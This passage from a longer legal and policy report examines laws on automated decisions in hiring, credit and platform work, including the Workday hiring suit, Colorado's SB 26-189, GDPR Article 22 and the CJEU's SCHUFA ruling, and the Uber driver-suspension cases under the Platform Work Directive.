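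The applicants also wanted the employers' data on who had applied. In 2025, Lin had thought Workday could probably supply this, since its contracts let the company disclose customers' data under a court order. Beeler decided that this clause did not give Workday control of the data, so the applicants had to ask the employers, some of which had already told them to ask Workday. She encouraged everyone to work together and ordered Workday to hand over the reports it files with the federal government on its own workforce.

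The applicants are now asking to represent whole classes of people who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 there is "no evidence" that its AI scored them. It says the three features came from two companies, used different training data and worked differently for each customer. It also argues that recruiters made the decisions, so a court could only determine job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. It adds that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data they had obtained did not include it.

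Another of Workday's arguments is weaker than it looks. In its filing, Workday compares 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature with nearly 500 that had not, and points out that applicants describe the same outcomes from both groups, rejection or silence, which might suggest that the AI made no difference. But people joined this case because employers had turned them down, so their statements would describe rejections whether or not the feature was on. A useful comparison would use the records of everyone who applied, including those who got interviews, to test whether older applicants did worse where the feature was on.

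The point about recruiters is more serious. In 2025, Lin reasoned that whether the software disadvantages older applicants is a single question, regardless of how much weight each employer gives the scores. That may be right about the scores, but at least under Chang's test, whether Workday was an employer's agent depends on what the employer did with them. It is hard to see how 15,000 people could prove that in one trial unless recruiters nearly everywhere behaved alike. If Lin breaks up the collective, each applicant would have to sue alone over a job they might not have got anyway, and few would. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

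No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates against anyone, or whether Workday was in fact an agent.

### One applicant under Colorado's new law

Many of those 15,000 applicants cannot tell whether an AI scored them. From 1 January 2027, employers in Colorado will have to tell people before an AI scores them. Governor Jared Polis signed the law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it divides the duties between developers and deployers.

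Suppose a bookkeeper applies to a Denver hospital for a payroll job in February 2027. The hospital screens applicants with a program it bought from a vendor. The program misreads the dates on her CV as showing a six-year gap in her career and gives her a low score. A recruiter interviews ten applicants with high scores and rejects the rest.

The law applies when a company uses *automated decision-making technology*, broadly software whose output helps to settle what happens to a person, to "materially influence" a consequential decision such as hiring. The hospital could not avoid the law by saying that its recruiter made the final decision, because the recruiter never opened the bookkeeper's file and the score was the reason for the outcome. Workday's standard reply, that customers decide, would not exempt a tool like this either. "Materially influence" will be harder to apply where a recruiter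 reads every application and also sees the score, because the recruiter may sincerely say that the score made no difference.

The vendor must first give the hospital documents about the program, so the hospital should know something about what it has bought before relying on it. If the vendor warns in them of problems with unusual CV formats and the hospital ignores the warning, the hospital will struggle to blame the vendor.

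Next, the hospital must notify her before it uses the program on her. Giving notice takes little effort, and would have spared Mobley and the others much of their present dispute. But she can do little with the notice except withdraw her application, and if most large employers use such software, she will see the same notice everywhere.

The hospital has 30 days after rejecting her to explain why. The explanation is useful to her only if it is specific. "Your experience did not match our requirements" would not reveal the mistake, but "the system identified no employment between 2018 and 2024" would, and she could then use her right to have the information corrected. The baker with the phantom debt needed the same remedy. Correction does not help an applicant whose details are accurate but whose score is low because the program gives too much weight to something irrelevant.

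The bookkeeper can also ask for a human to review the decision, where that is commercially reasonable. A hospital with forty applicants for a payroll job could hardly call a ten-minute review unreasonable. A retailer with 50,000 applicants for Christmas work probably would, yet its applicants' files are the ones a person is least likely to have read. The review may also come too late, because a hospital that waits 30 days to explain its decision may well have filled the job. A reviewer who then finds that she deserved an interview can offer her an apology or a place in the next round, but the law's procedures do not create another vacancy.

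Finally, the law requires records to be kept for three years. These would let an investigator compare her case with those of other applicants, if someone requests them before they are deleted. Mobley's collective reaches back to September 2020, but he did not get permission to notify its members until May 2025. By then, an employer that kept records for exactly three years would have deleted the earliest ones.

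### What Colorado gave up

SB 26-189 replaced a more ambitious law, SB 24-205, which Colorado passed in 2024. The legislature postponed the earlier law's start date from February to June 2026, then repealed the law before it took effect.

| | 2024 act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | "High-risk" systems that are a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision | Technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision |
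| Duty of care to prevent discrimination | Yes, for developers and deployers | No |
| Impact assessments by deployers | At least once a year | No |
| Explanation and correction after an adverse decision | Yes | Yes, with 30 days for the explanation |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

The 2024 act centred on a duty to take reasonable care to protect people from *algorithmic discrimination*, meaning unlawful differences in how an AI system treats or affects protected groups. If a company met the act's other requirements, including the assessments, a court would have presumed that it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise (a *rebuttable presumption*).

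The argument for those duties is that an individual applicant cannot see discrimination. Suppose the hospital's program scores people over 50 a little lower than equally qualified younger ones. Each would get an accurate explanation of a low score, and none would have a wrong date to correct. The pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of scores, which the vendor and the hospital have. *Mobley* gives this argument some support. Beeler protected Workday's bias tests partly because the company had run them for legal advice and had not given the data to a regulator. A company would have found it harder to say that about an assessment required by statute.

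Businesses objected to the cost of the assessments and to the uncertainty of a duty they might learn they had breached only when the attorney general sued. A small firm that buys a program off the shelf has little chance of testing it properly. Polis had signed the 2024 act with reservations, telling legislators that it might hold back innovation and that it departed from the usual practice in discrimination law by regulating results regardless of intent. The second complaint is overstated for hiring, where federal law has long allowed claims for disparate impact, as Mobley's case illustrates. But opponents can fairly reply that applicants therefore already had a remedy for discriminatory results and instead lacked information, some of which the 2026 law supplies.

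The law gives this information to individuals, though, and evidence of disparate impact comes from results across many applicants. Dropping the duty of care was a defensible response to the complaint about uncertainty. Colorado could still have required large vendors to measure how their tools score different groups and report the results, which would have cost much less than an assessment by every deployer.

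### Enforcement and the challenges to the law

The bookkeeper cannot sue the hospital under SB 26-189. Only the attorney general can enforce it, so if the explanation never arrives, she can complain to that office and hope it acts. If the error affected thousands of applicants, public enforcement may help her more than a right to sue that she could not afford to use, but if it was isolated, she will probably get nothing. If she suspects discrimination, she can still sue under the federal laws that Mobley used, and the hospital's notice and explanation would be useful evidence.

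Much also depends on how the attorney general interprets the law's looser terms. The attorney general could use rules or published guidance to specify, for example, what an explanation must contain and how many applicants would make human review commercially unreasonable. Without such rules or guidance, each employer will initially decide both points for itself.

Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged Colorado's AI legislation in court. A judge hearing any such challenge would have little reason to rule on the duty of care, because Colorado has repealed it. Companies could still object under the First Amendment to the duties to notify and explain, which compel them to speak. That case would be harder to win, because American courts are generally more tolerant of rules that make a business disclose plain facts about its own services than of rules that make it express an opinion.

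The federal government has also applied pressure. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination by name. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, but Congress can pass a law that *preempts*, or overrides, state rules, and a federal court can strike down a state law that conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Colorado has removed the provision that the order singled out, the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A federal law that preempted all state regulation of AI could still override the requirements for notice, explanation and human review.

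## Credit scores and the European right to a human decision

Workday says that its software only informs employers, who then decide whom to hire. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, made much the same argument about the scores it sells to banks. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, rejected SCHUFA's argument and held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision about the borrower, even when a different company refuses the loan.

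They were interpreting Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 goes further than Colorado's law because it bars companies from leaving certain decisions to a machine unless an exception applies.

### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

France's data protection law of 6 January 1978 barred courts from basing any judgement of a person's behaviour on an automated profile. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. People also had a right to know and challenge the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

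*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) recounts how the 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the idea to the whole EU. The directive gave people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated evaluation of, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. The GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, kept this right as Article 22 and added references to *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

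### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The GDPR does not define "decision", so SCHUFA's case depended on what the word meant.

The word "solely" causes the most trouble in practice. In 2017 the EU's privacy regulators, then called the Article 29 Working Party, said in guidelines that a token review does not count as human involvement and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In the baker's case, a European bank would say that its loan officer made the decision, and the baker could argue that the officer had merely passed on the score.

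A legal effect is a change in someone's rights, such as the end of a contract or the refusal of a social benefit. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of "similarly significant" effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. Most targeted advertising does not have a similarly significant effect.

There are three exceptions. A company may leave a decision to software if:

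- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

The Working Party read "necessary" narrowly. A company could not use the contract exception if a less intrusive method would work equally well, but the Working Party recognized that a huge number of applications might make routine human review impractical. Consent is an awkward basis for lending because the GDPR requires people to give it freely, and a bank may turn away applicants who refuse consent.

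A company that relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 sets tighter limits on decisions that use health, ethnicity and other sensitive data. Unlike California's law for insurers' doctors, it does not list what the human reviewer must look at, so a bank could formally comply by having an employee glance at the same score.

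The Working Party read Article 22 as a prohibition on such decisions that applies whether or not anyone objects, and the CJEU agreed in the SCHUFA case. Without that reading, a bank might argue that the article's wording, a "right not to be subject" to these decisions, lets it automate its refusals until a customer objects.

### SCHUFA: a score as a decision

The case began when a lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to erase some that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors it used and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information to its customers, who made the decisions.

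OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who declined in June 2020 to take action against SCHUFA. OQ then challenged the refusal in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

The judges gave "decision" a broad meaning that could include calculating the probability that someone will repay. They treated the "solely" condition as met because the question before them assumed that SCHUFA's computers produced the score automatically. On the effects, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's findings that a bank "draws strongly" on the score it receives and that a low score leads to refusal in almost every case. The score therefore affected the borrower significantly even before the bank replied.

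The judges rejected the objection that a score is only a preparatory step and that nothing happens to the borrower until the bank acts. They considered what would follow if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The GDPR gives people a right to information about the logic of an automated decision. OQ could not have used that right against SCHUFA, which could explain the score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. OQ might have been able to use it against the bank, but a bank that buys a score generally does not know how the agency calculated it.

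Any lender and agency could have produced this gap by splitting the work between them. Judge Lin worried about a similar gap in *Mobley*.

The ruling still allows credit scoring, and an agency can rely on one of the exceptions. SCHUFA's strongest basis for an exception was a German statute on scoring. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this statute met the GDPR's requirements, and the CJEU left that question for the Wiesbaden court to decide. The contract exception is less certain, because an agency normally has no contract with the borrower and would have to rely on the contract the borrower wants with the bank.

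A practical weakness of the ruling is that whether a score counts as a decision depends on how someone else uses it. The same score could be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to a bank that refuses everyone below 90, but only information when the bank's staff also study payslips and savings. After the judgment, SCHUFA said that most of its customers did not rely on the score alone. To prove otherwise, a borrower needs evidence from the bank's files, and the applicants suing Workday face the same difficulty. Courts could ease this problem by requiring the agency to show how its customers use the scores, since the GDPR already requires companies to demonstrate that they comply.

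The borrower may also win a review at the credit agency rather than at the bank. An agency employee can correct a mistaken entry and recalculate the score, but cannot grant the loan. Article 22 does not oblige the bank to reopen the application unless the bank's own refusal also counts as an automated decision.

### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*: what an explanation must contain

The SCHUFA ruling lets a borrower demand an explanation from the agency, and in February 2025 the CJEU decided what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated CK as a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order, and a federal court found that the agency had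 broken the GDPR by neither supplying the information nor justifying its refusal.

CK still did not get an explanation. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided the agency had already done enough, although the agency had given CK nothing more since the ruling. CK challenged that decision, and a Vienna court referred the case to the CJEU.

The judges held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the particular result, not just how credit scoring works in general. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because the GDPR requires information to be concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

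In the baker's case, such an explanation might read: "Our records show an unpaid debt of €4,000. Without it, your score would have been 94 instead of 81, and we would have approved the loan." She would see the mistake at once. A borrower whose data is accurate would learn less. If her score fell because she had moved house three times, she would learn that the moves mattered, but not whether people who move often default more.

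Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally excluded access to information that would reveal a company's trade secrets. The CJEU ruled out such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. This is fair to a company with a real secret, since a competitor cannot obtain its model simply by making an access request, but the applicant may have to wait while an authority or court examines the claim.

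According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information. The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation for some decisions.

### The Commission's proposal to loosen the rule

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus*, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission presented the package as a way to cut companies' compliance costs, with savings of €5 billion by 2029. One amendment would have rewritten the start of Article 22.

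The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, a draft from February 2026, would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that a company "may" make them, but "only where" one of the three exceptions applies. All other automated decisions would still be forbidden, so the change is smaller than it seems. But losing the word "right" might matter in a doubtful case, because European courts tend to interpret individual rights generously.

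The change to the contract exception would have had a much larger effect. A company could have treated an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present, on the Working Party's reading, a bank has to justify leaving the decision to a machine. Under the proposal, it might only have had to show that the contract required some decision. Loan applications, job applications, insurance quotations and phone contracts all require one, so the exception could have covered most of the decisions that Article 22 was meant to restrict. The Commission kept the rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

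Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, at first resisted the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council's first compromise text appeared to drop them, which EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, restored the "right not to be subject" and set out the safeguards in full. But under its preamble, a company may use a solely automated process even if a human could have made the decision. A company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive. The governments seem to have kept the older language of a right but moved back towards the Commission's position on the point with the most practical effect.

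EU governments agreed on their Digital Omnibus negotiating position on 21 October 2026. News reports, including White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, concentrated on cookies, AI training and the definition of personal data. The May draft is therefore a better guide to the governments' thinking on Article 22, although the final position may differ.

None of this is law. The European Parliament has to adopt its own position before the two sides can negotiate, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). The privacy group noyb judged that 248 amendments from the largest political group, the centre-right EPP, would weaken privacy. Divisions within the EPP also caused a pause in Parliament's talks, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish employers'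 federation, Svenskt Näringsliv.

Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, said at a conference in November that he hoped for Parliament's position in the first quarter of 2027. Duball, in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, reports that Kai Zenner, an adviser to an EPP member, expected the work to run past February. Until the EU adopts an amendment, the current Article 22 and the two CJEU rulings apply.

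### Britain's new rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. A company may now make significant decisions by software alone, even if none of the three exceptions applies. The old restrictions largely remain where a decision relies on sensitive data.

In return, the company must give people information about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". To judge whether involvement was meaningful, a company must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. This would help the baker, because her officer had only the score. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, so the government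 could make the test stricter or looser without a new act.

The British act would allow her bank to drop the officer, provided it reviewed the refusal properly when she asked. British judges may consider the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it, so it is unsettled whether a credit agency in Britain makes a "decision" when it calculates a score.

### Human review before or after the refusal

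The current EU rule, the proposed EU rule and the British act all provide for human involvement at some point. They differ in how often a company must involve a human before it refuses someone, and how often it can wait until the person refused complains.

The case for waiting is partly about cost. A lender may earn less on a small loan than it would pay an employee to study the application, so a strict rule could lead it to stop offering such loans or make them slower and more expensive. Automatic approval also suits the many customers who want the money that day. McGrath told the conference that simplification "does not mean lowering standards or weakening protections". Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' group, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was retreating from simplification.

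A better argument is that compulsory review is often done badly, as it was at Cigna. A company that reviewed only contested refusals could spend half an hour on each.

EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. The main argument against relying on review on request is that hardly anyone contests a refusal. Cigna expected few patients to appeal, and a borrower has even less reason to, since she can apply to another bank and may never learn that the first one relied on a false record. If software makes the same mistake about thousands of people, a review on request corrects it only for the few who ask. A competent employee who sees every refusal might notice the pattern, though that is unlikely with only two minutes for each file.

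Some supporters of reform doubt that new wording would change much. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that the regulators who have read the GDPR broadly would read its new exemptions narrowly. They might, for example, still treat the word "necessary" as a real limit on the contract exception.

Allowing automated refusals would be easier to defend if every refusal came with the kind of explanation the CJEU described in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Under the GDPR, people have to ask for this explanation, and many do not know they can. If the explanation cites a debt the borrower has already repaid, she knows she has something to contest. For small loans, explaining every refusal would probably correct more mistakes than having an employee look quickly at each file. Refusing someone a mortgage or a job does enough damage to justify a proper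 human review beforehand.

### Who can enforce Article 22

Anyone can complain to a national data protection authority without paying for a lawyer. The authority can order a company to change its practice and fine it up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the authority does too little, the person can take it to court, as OQ did. The CJEU ruled more than three years after the commissioner refused to act on OQ's complaint, and the case still had to go back to the court in Wiesbaden.

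People can also sue the company for compensation. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the CJEU held that a claimant must prove actual damage, however minor. Someone who was refused a loan must also show that the breach caused their loss, which is difficult if the bank can argue that a human would have refused the loan too. Charities and consumer groups can bring complaints and claims for people who authorise them, and EU law also requires member states to let approved bodies sue on behalf of groups of consumers. Group claims suit credit scoring better than individual claims, because each borrower may have lost little and the same model scored them all.

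Fines over automated lending have been modest. In 2023 Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 after its software rejected a credit card application from a customer with a high income and a good credit record. When the customer asked why, the bank described its scoring only in general terms. Hamburg's commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 for similar failures.

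In August 2026 the Dutch authority imposed a much larger fine, almost €825 million, on Uber for automatically suspending drivers' accounts. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists Article 22 and the duty to inform people as the legal grounds. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, calls it the second-largest penalty under European privacy law. Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that Uber has appealed. The fine does not compensate the drivers, who would have to claim damages separately.

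## Platform workers whose accounts are suspended by software

The Dutch authority fined Uber for suspensions in which, it said, no human took part. In an earlier case, Uber employees had approved the removal of four drivers, and judges in Amsterdam had to decide whether those employees had played a real part in the decision.

### The Uber and Ola judgments

Three of the drivers worked in Britain and one in Portugal, according to a news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps drivers obtain their data, brought the appeal to support them. Uber had told each driver that it had closed their account for fraud and that the decision was final. In three of the four messages, Uber did not specify what the driver had supposedly done.

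*Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes how Uber said it reached these decisions. A program called ERAF used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Two members of a risk team then made the decision, and internal protocols required them to consider more than the program's findings. A lower court accepted this explanation in 2021. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, Uber said that the team investigated each warning and that both employees had to agree before closing an account.

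On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for three of the four drivers. Uber had described its general procedure but did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions about these three. The judges also saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. The court concluded that the employees' reviews were little more than a "purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. Uber had therefore broken the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions.

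The fourth driver lost because Uber had held an interview before closing the account. It is sensible for a court to look for an interview, because a driver accused of taking a detour to inflate a fare can explain that the road was closed, which may not be in the software's data. But an interview is only partial evidence of a meaningful review, since the employee conducting it could have no power to overrule the software.

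The company lost largely because it did not produce evidence that it should have had, as with Air Canada's missing fare. The court did not find that the risk team had approved decisions without reviewing them.

The court gave two other judgments that day, one involving Ola, another ride-hailing company. Across the three cases, drivers wanted to know how software matched them with passengers, set fares and estimated how likely they were to commit fraud. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) reports that the judges granted most of the requests. The companies had to disclose the factors the software used and their general weight, and could not withhold everything as a trade secret.

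However, the judges limited this right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš objects that a driver also needs an explanation when a human made the final decision but relied mostly on an algorithm. Uber was slow to obey the order it received, and Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, records a penalty in October 2023 of €584,000, plus €4,000 a day, for failing to comply.

### What the Platform Work Directive adds

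The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, applies to companies that organise paid work through an app or website. Its rules on algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees.

Article 2(1)(i) closes the gap that Metikoš criticised by defining automated decision-making systems as those used to "take or support" decisions that significantly affect workers. A platform therefore cannot avoid explaining its software by having an employee make the final decision.

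Under Article 10(5), a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision "of equivalent detriment". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 10(5) has no exceptions. The proposed changes to Article 22 would not remove this requirement, because it is in a separate law.

Article 10(2) of the directive also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee automated decisions and evaluate their effects. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the authority to override those decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing that job.

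This rule would protect someone in the loan officer's position, but a breach could be difficult to prove. A platform is unlikely to cite frequent overrides as its reason for dismissing someone, and it can discourage overrides by setting a target of thirty cases an hour. Under Article 23, if workers establish facts suggesting that a platform dismissed them for using their rights under the directive, the platform must prove that it had another reason. But Article 23 applies to the couriers and drivers, and the directive gives overseers no similar help.

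It is also unclear whether the employee who approves a suspension counts as an overseer. Article 10(2) covers people whose function is "oversight and evaluation", while Article 10(5) requires only "a human being". A platform could give the required training and authority to a small audit team and leave daily suspensions to temporary staff who have neither. National legislators could prevent this by applying the same requirements to both groups.

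### One suspended courier

Suppose a courier in Vilnius delivers meals through an app. On Monday 1 March 2027, the platform's software reports that she marked three meals as delivered while her phone was two streets away from the customers. She had delivered all three, but her old phone had recorded the wrong location. The software recommends suspending her. The directive sets the minimum protection that national law must give her.

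The platform should have told her in writing, by her first working day, which data its software uses, which factors matter most, and on what grounds she could lose her account (Article 9). If this document mentions location data, she at least has reason to suspect that her phone's location data played a part in the suspension.

**1 March.** An employee must decide whether to suspend her (Article 10(5)). If the employee suspends her, she must get written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect (Article 11(1)). She would learn almost nothing from "suspected fraud", which is roughly what three of the Amsterdam drivers were told. If the reasons list the three deliveries, she can ask the customers or restaurants for help.

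The platform must also give her access to a contact person who can discuss and clarify the facts and reasons. That person must have the competence, training and authority to do this, but the directive does not clearly require the authority to restore her account. She could end up with someone much like the baker's "customer decisions contact".

**11 March.** After ten days of trying to resolve the matter by telephone, she requests a review. Her representative could do this for her if national law allows it. The platform must send a precise, reasoned written reply within two weeks of receiving the request (Article 11(2)), which means by 25 March. Article 11(2) does not require a different employee to carry out the review, although Article 11 is headed "Human review".

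If the suspension violated her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision" (Article 11(3)). This period began on 1 March and ended on the 15th, ten days before the platform had to answer her. The two deadlines coincide only if a worker asks for a review on the day of the suspension, so she would be wise to ask then.

The words "infringes the rights" create a further difficulty. If the worker's contract lets the platform suspend her on reasonable suspicion, the platform may argue that it made an honest mistake and infringed no right. A court might well disagree, but the directive would protect her better if it also required platforms to correct decisions based on wrong facts.

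Even if she gets her account back, she has still lost income. She can seek compensation under Article 18 for a breach of her rights under the directive, and Article 19 lets a union or another suitable body bring or support her case. Under Article 21, the court can order the platform to disclose evidence, including confidential information if the court protects it. Patients and job applicants in the American cases have spent years arguing over access to such evidence.

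Article 11(3) also requires a platform that has infringed a worker's rights to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the software or no longer using it. If other couriers were suspended because of the same location error, her complaint could help them too.

Article 11(5) excludes self-employed people who are "business users" as defined in a 2019 regulation on online platforms, broadly traders who use a platform to sell goods or services to consumers. Platforms may argue that some independent drivers are business users. Even if those drivers are, a human must still make any decision to suspend them, because the exclusion does not apply to Article 10.

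### The employee who approves everything

Article 10(5) does not specify what the human must read before suspending someone, or how long they must spend reading it. On a literal reading, a platform could comply by paying an employee to approve every suspension its software proposes.

The Amsterdam judgments suggest that a European court would reject that reading, because the GDPR still applies alongside the directive. A court could also reasonably hold that someone who approves whatever appears on the screen has not "taken" a decision. Rijo reports that the Dutch data protection authority wrote in 2025 draft guidance on meaningful intervention that reviewers must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted.

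Detecting such an employee is harder. At least every two years, platforms must involve workers' representatives in evaluating how decisions taken or supported by their software affect workers (Article 10(1)). The directive does not require the evaluation to include how often staff reject the software's proposals. Even that figure would be ambiguous, because an employee who approves 99 per cent of proposals may be careless or may be working with accurate software.

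A regulator could learn more by comparing staff approvals with the results of later reviews. If staff approve nearly every proposed suspension but the platform reverses half of those that workers contest, staff are probably missing many mistakes at the first check. As with insurers' refusals, the regulator should also examine some suspensions that nobody contested.

Platforms can also punish workers without suspending their accounts. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even because of illness or a strike, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. A rider who gets hardly any shifts is not much better off than a suspended one. The phrase "equivalent detriment" may cover such reductions, but a gradual loss of work is harder to prove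 than a blocked account.

A case in the Netherlands goes further. According to Rechtspraak, the Dutch courts' website, the foundation WIE International claims that Uber breaches Article 22 whenever its software sets a driver's pay or allocates a ride without human involvement. If the foundation wins, Uber would have to change how the software works or find a legal exception, because it could hardly have an employee examine every trip.

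### Fraud, cost and mistaken suspensions

In the Amsterdam case, Uber made the serious argument that disclosing its anti-fraud methods would help people evade them and help its competitors. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reports that Uber told Reuters its temporary suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that humans reviewed any permanent ones. In some of these suspensions, the software had flagged drivers as possibly accepting trips they did not intend to complete.

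Article 10(5) has no emergency exception. Because a thief who has taken over a driver's account can do damage in minutes, a platform must have someone available at all hours to suspend accounts. An automatic freeze of an hour or two, followed by a proper review, would have been a reasonable exception for stolen accounts. Such an exception would be much harder to justify for low customer ratings, which rarely need action within an hour.

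The secrecy argument is weaker in an individual's case, because the platform can tell the courier which three deliveries it doubts without publishing the threshold that triggered the warning.

The staff time needed for human decisions depends on the number of suspensions. Uber called its €825 million fine disproportionate partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. One employee could have spent an hour on each case and finished in less than a month. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, reports the Dutch finding that some permanent deactivations for low ratings involved no human. Temporary suspensions for suspected fraud may be far more numerous and therefore take more staff time to review.

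Mistaken suspensions also do harm, mostly to the workers. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of these, or roughly one respondent in seven, were later cleared. The survey covered one American state, so its results cannot provide an error rate for Europe, but they are a reason to doubt that fraud software is accurate enough to act alone.

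In October 2026, fourteen Greek delivery workers' unions asked their labour ministry for stronger protections than the directive requires (Simits, 2026, *Delivery workers demand stronger protections as Greece prepares to adopt EU platform*).

### Four countries met the deadline

EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive.

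Germany and Denmark were among eight countries that had not published a draft by the day before the deadline, and France's labour minister had already said that France would be late. The CJEU can fine governments for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers.

A worker generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law includes it, so a courier suspended in Berlin this month still has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR.

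German couriers also often work for subcontractors. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support a proposal to make food delivery platforms employ their couriers directly. Article 3 of the directive requires equal protection for people hired through an intermediary, but lets each government decide how to provide it, including whether to make both companies liable. Without clear national rules, the platform and the subcontractor could each tell a suspended courier to ask the other.

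None of the four countries that met the deadline is known to have enforced the rule on human decisions yet. Article 24 assigns much of the enforcement to the authorities that already oversee the GDPR, so in Italy and Estonia the same regulator will handle both laws where personal data is involved. These authorities can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum. Each country must also set its own penalties for breaches of the national rules.

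The Uber fine shows how slow this kind of enforcement can be. A French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020, and the Dutch authority issued its decision six years later, about conduct that had ended in 2022. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

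## The EU AI Act and the new product liability rules

The Platform Work Directive protects only people who work through an app or website. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers many more decisions, from exam results to bank loans, and places duties on developers as well as deployers. It binds companies directly, without governments having to write it into national law first. But most of its rules on important decisions will not apply for at least another year.

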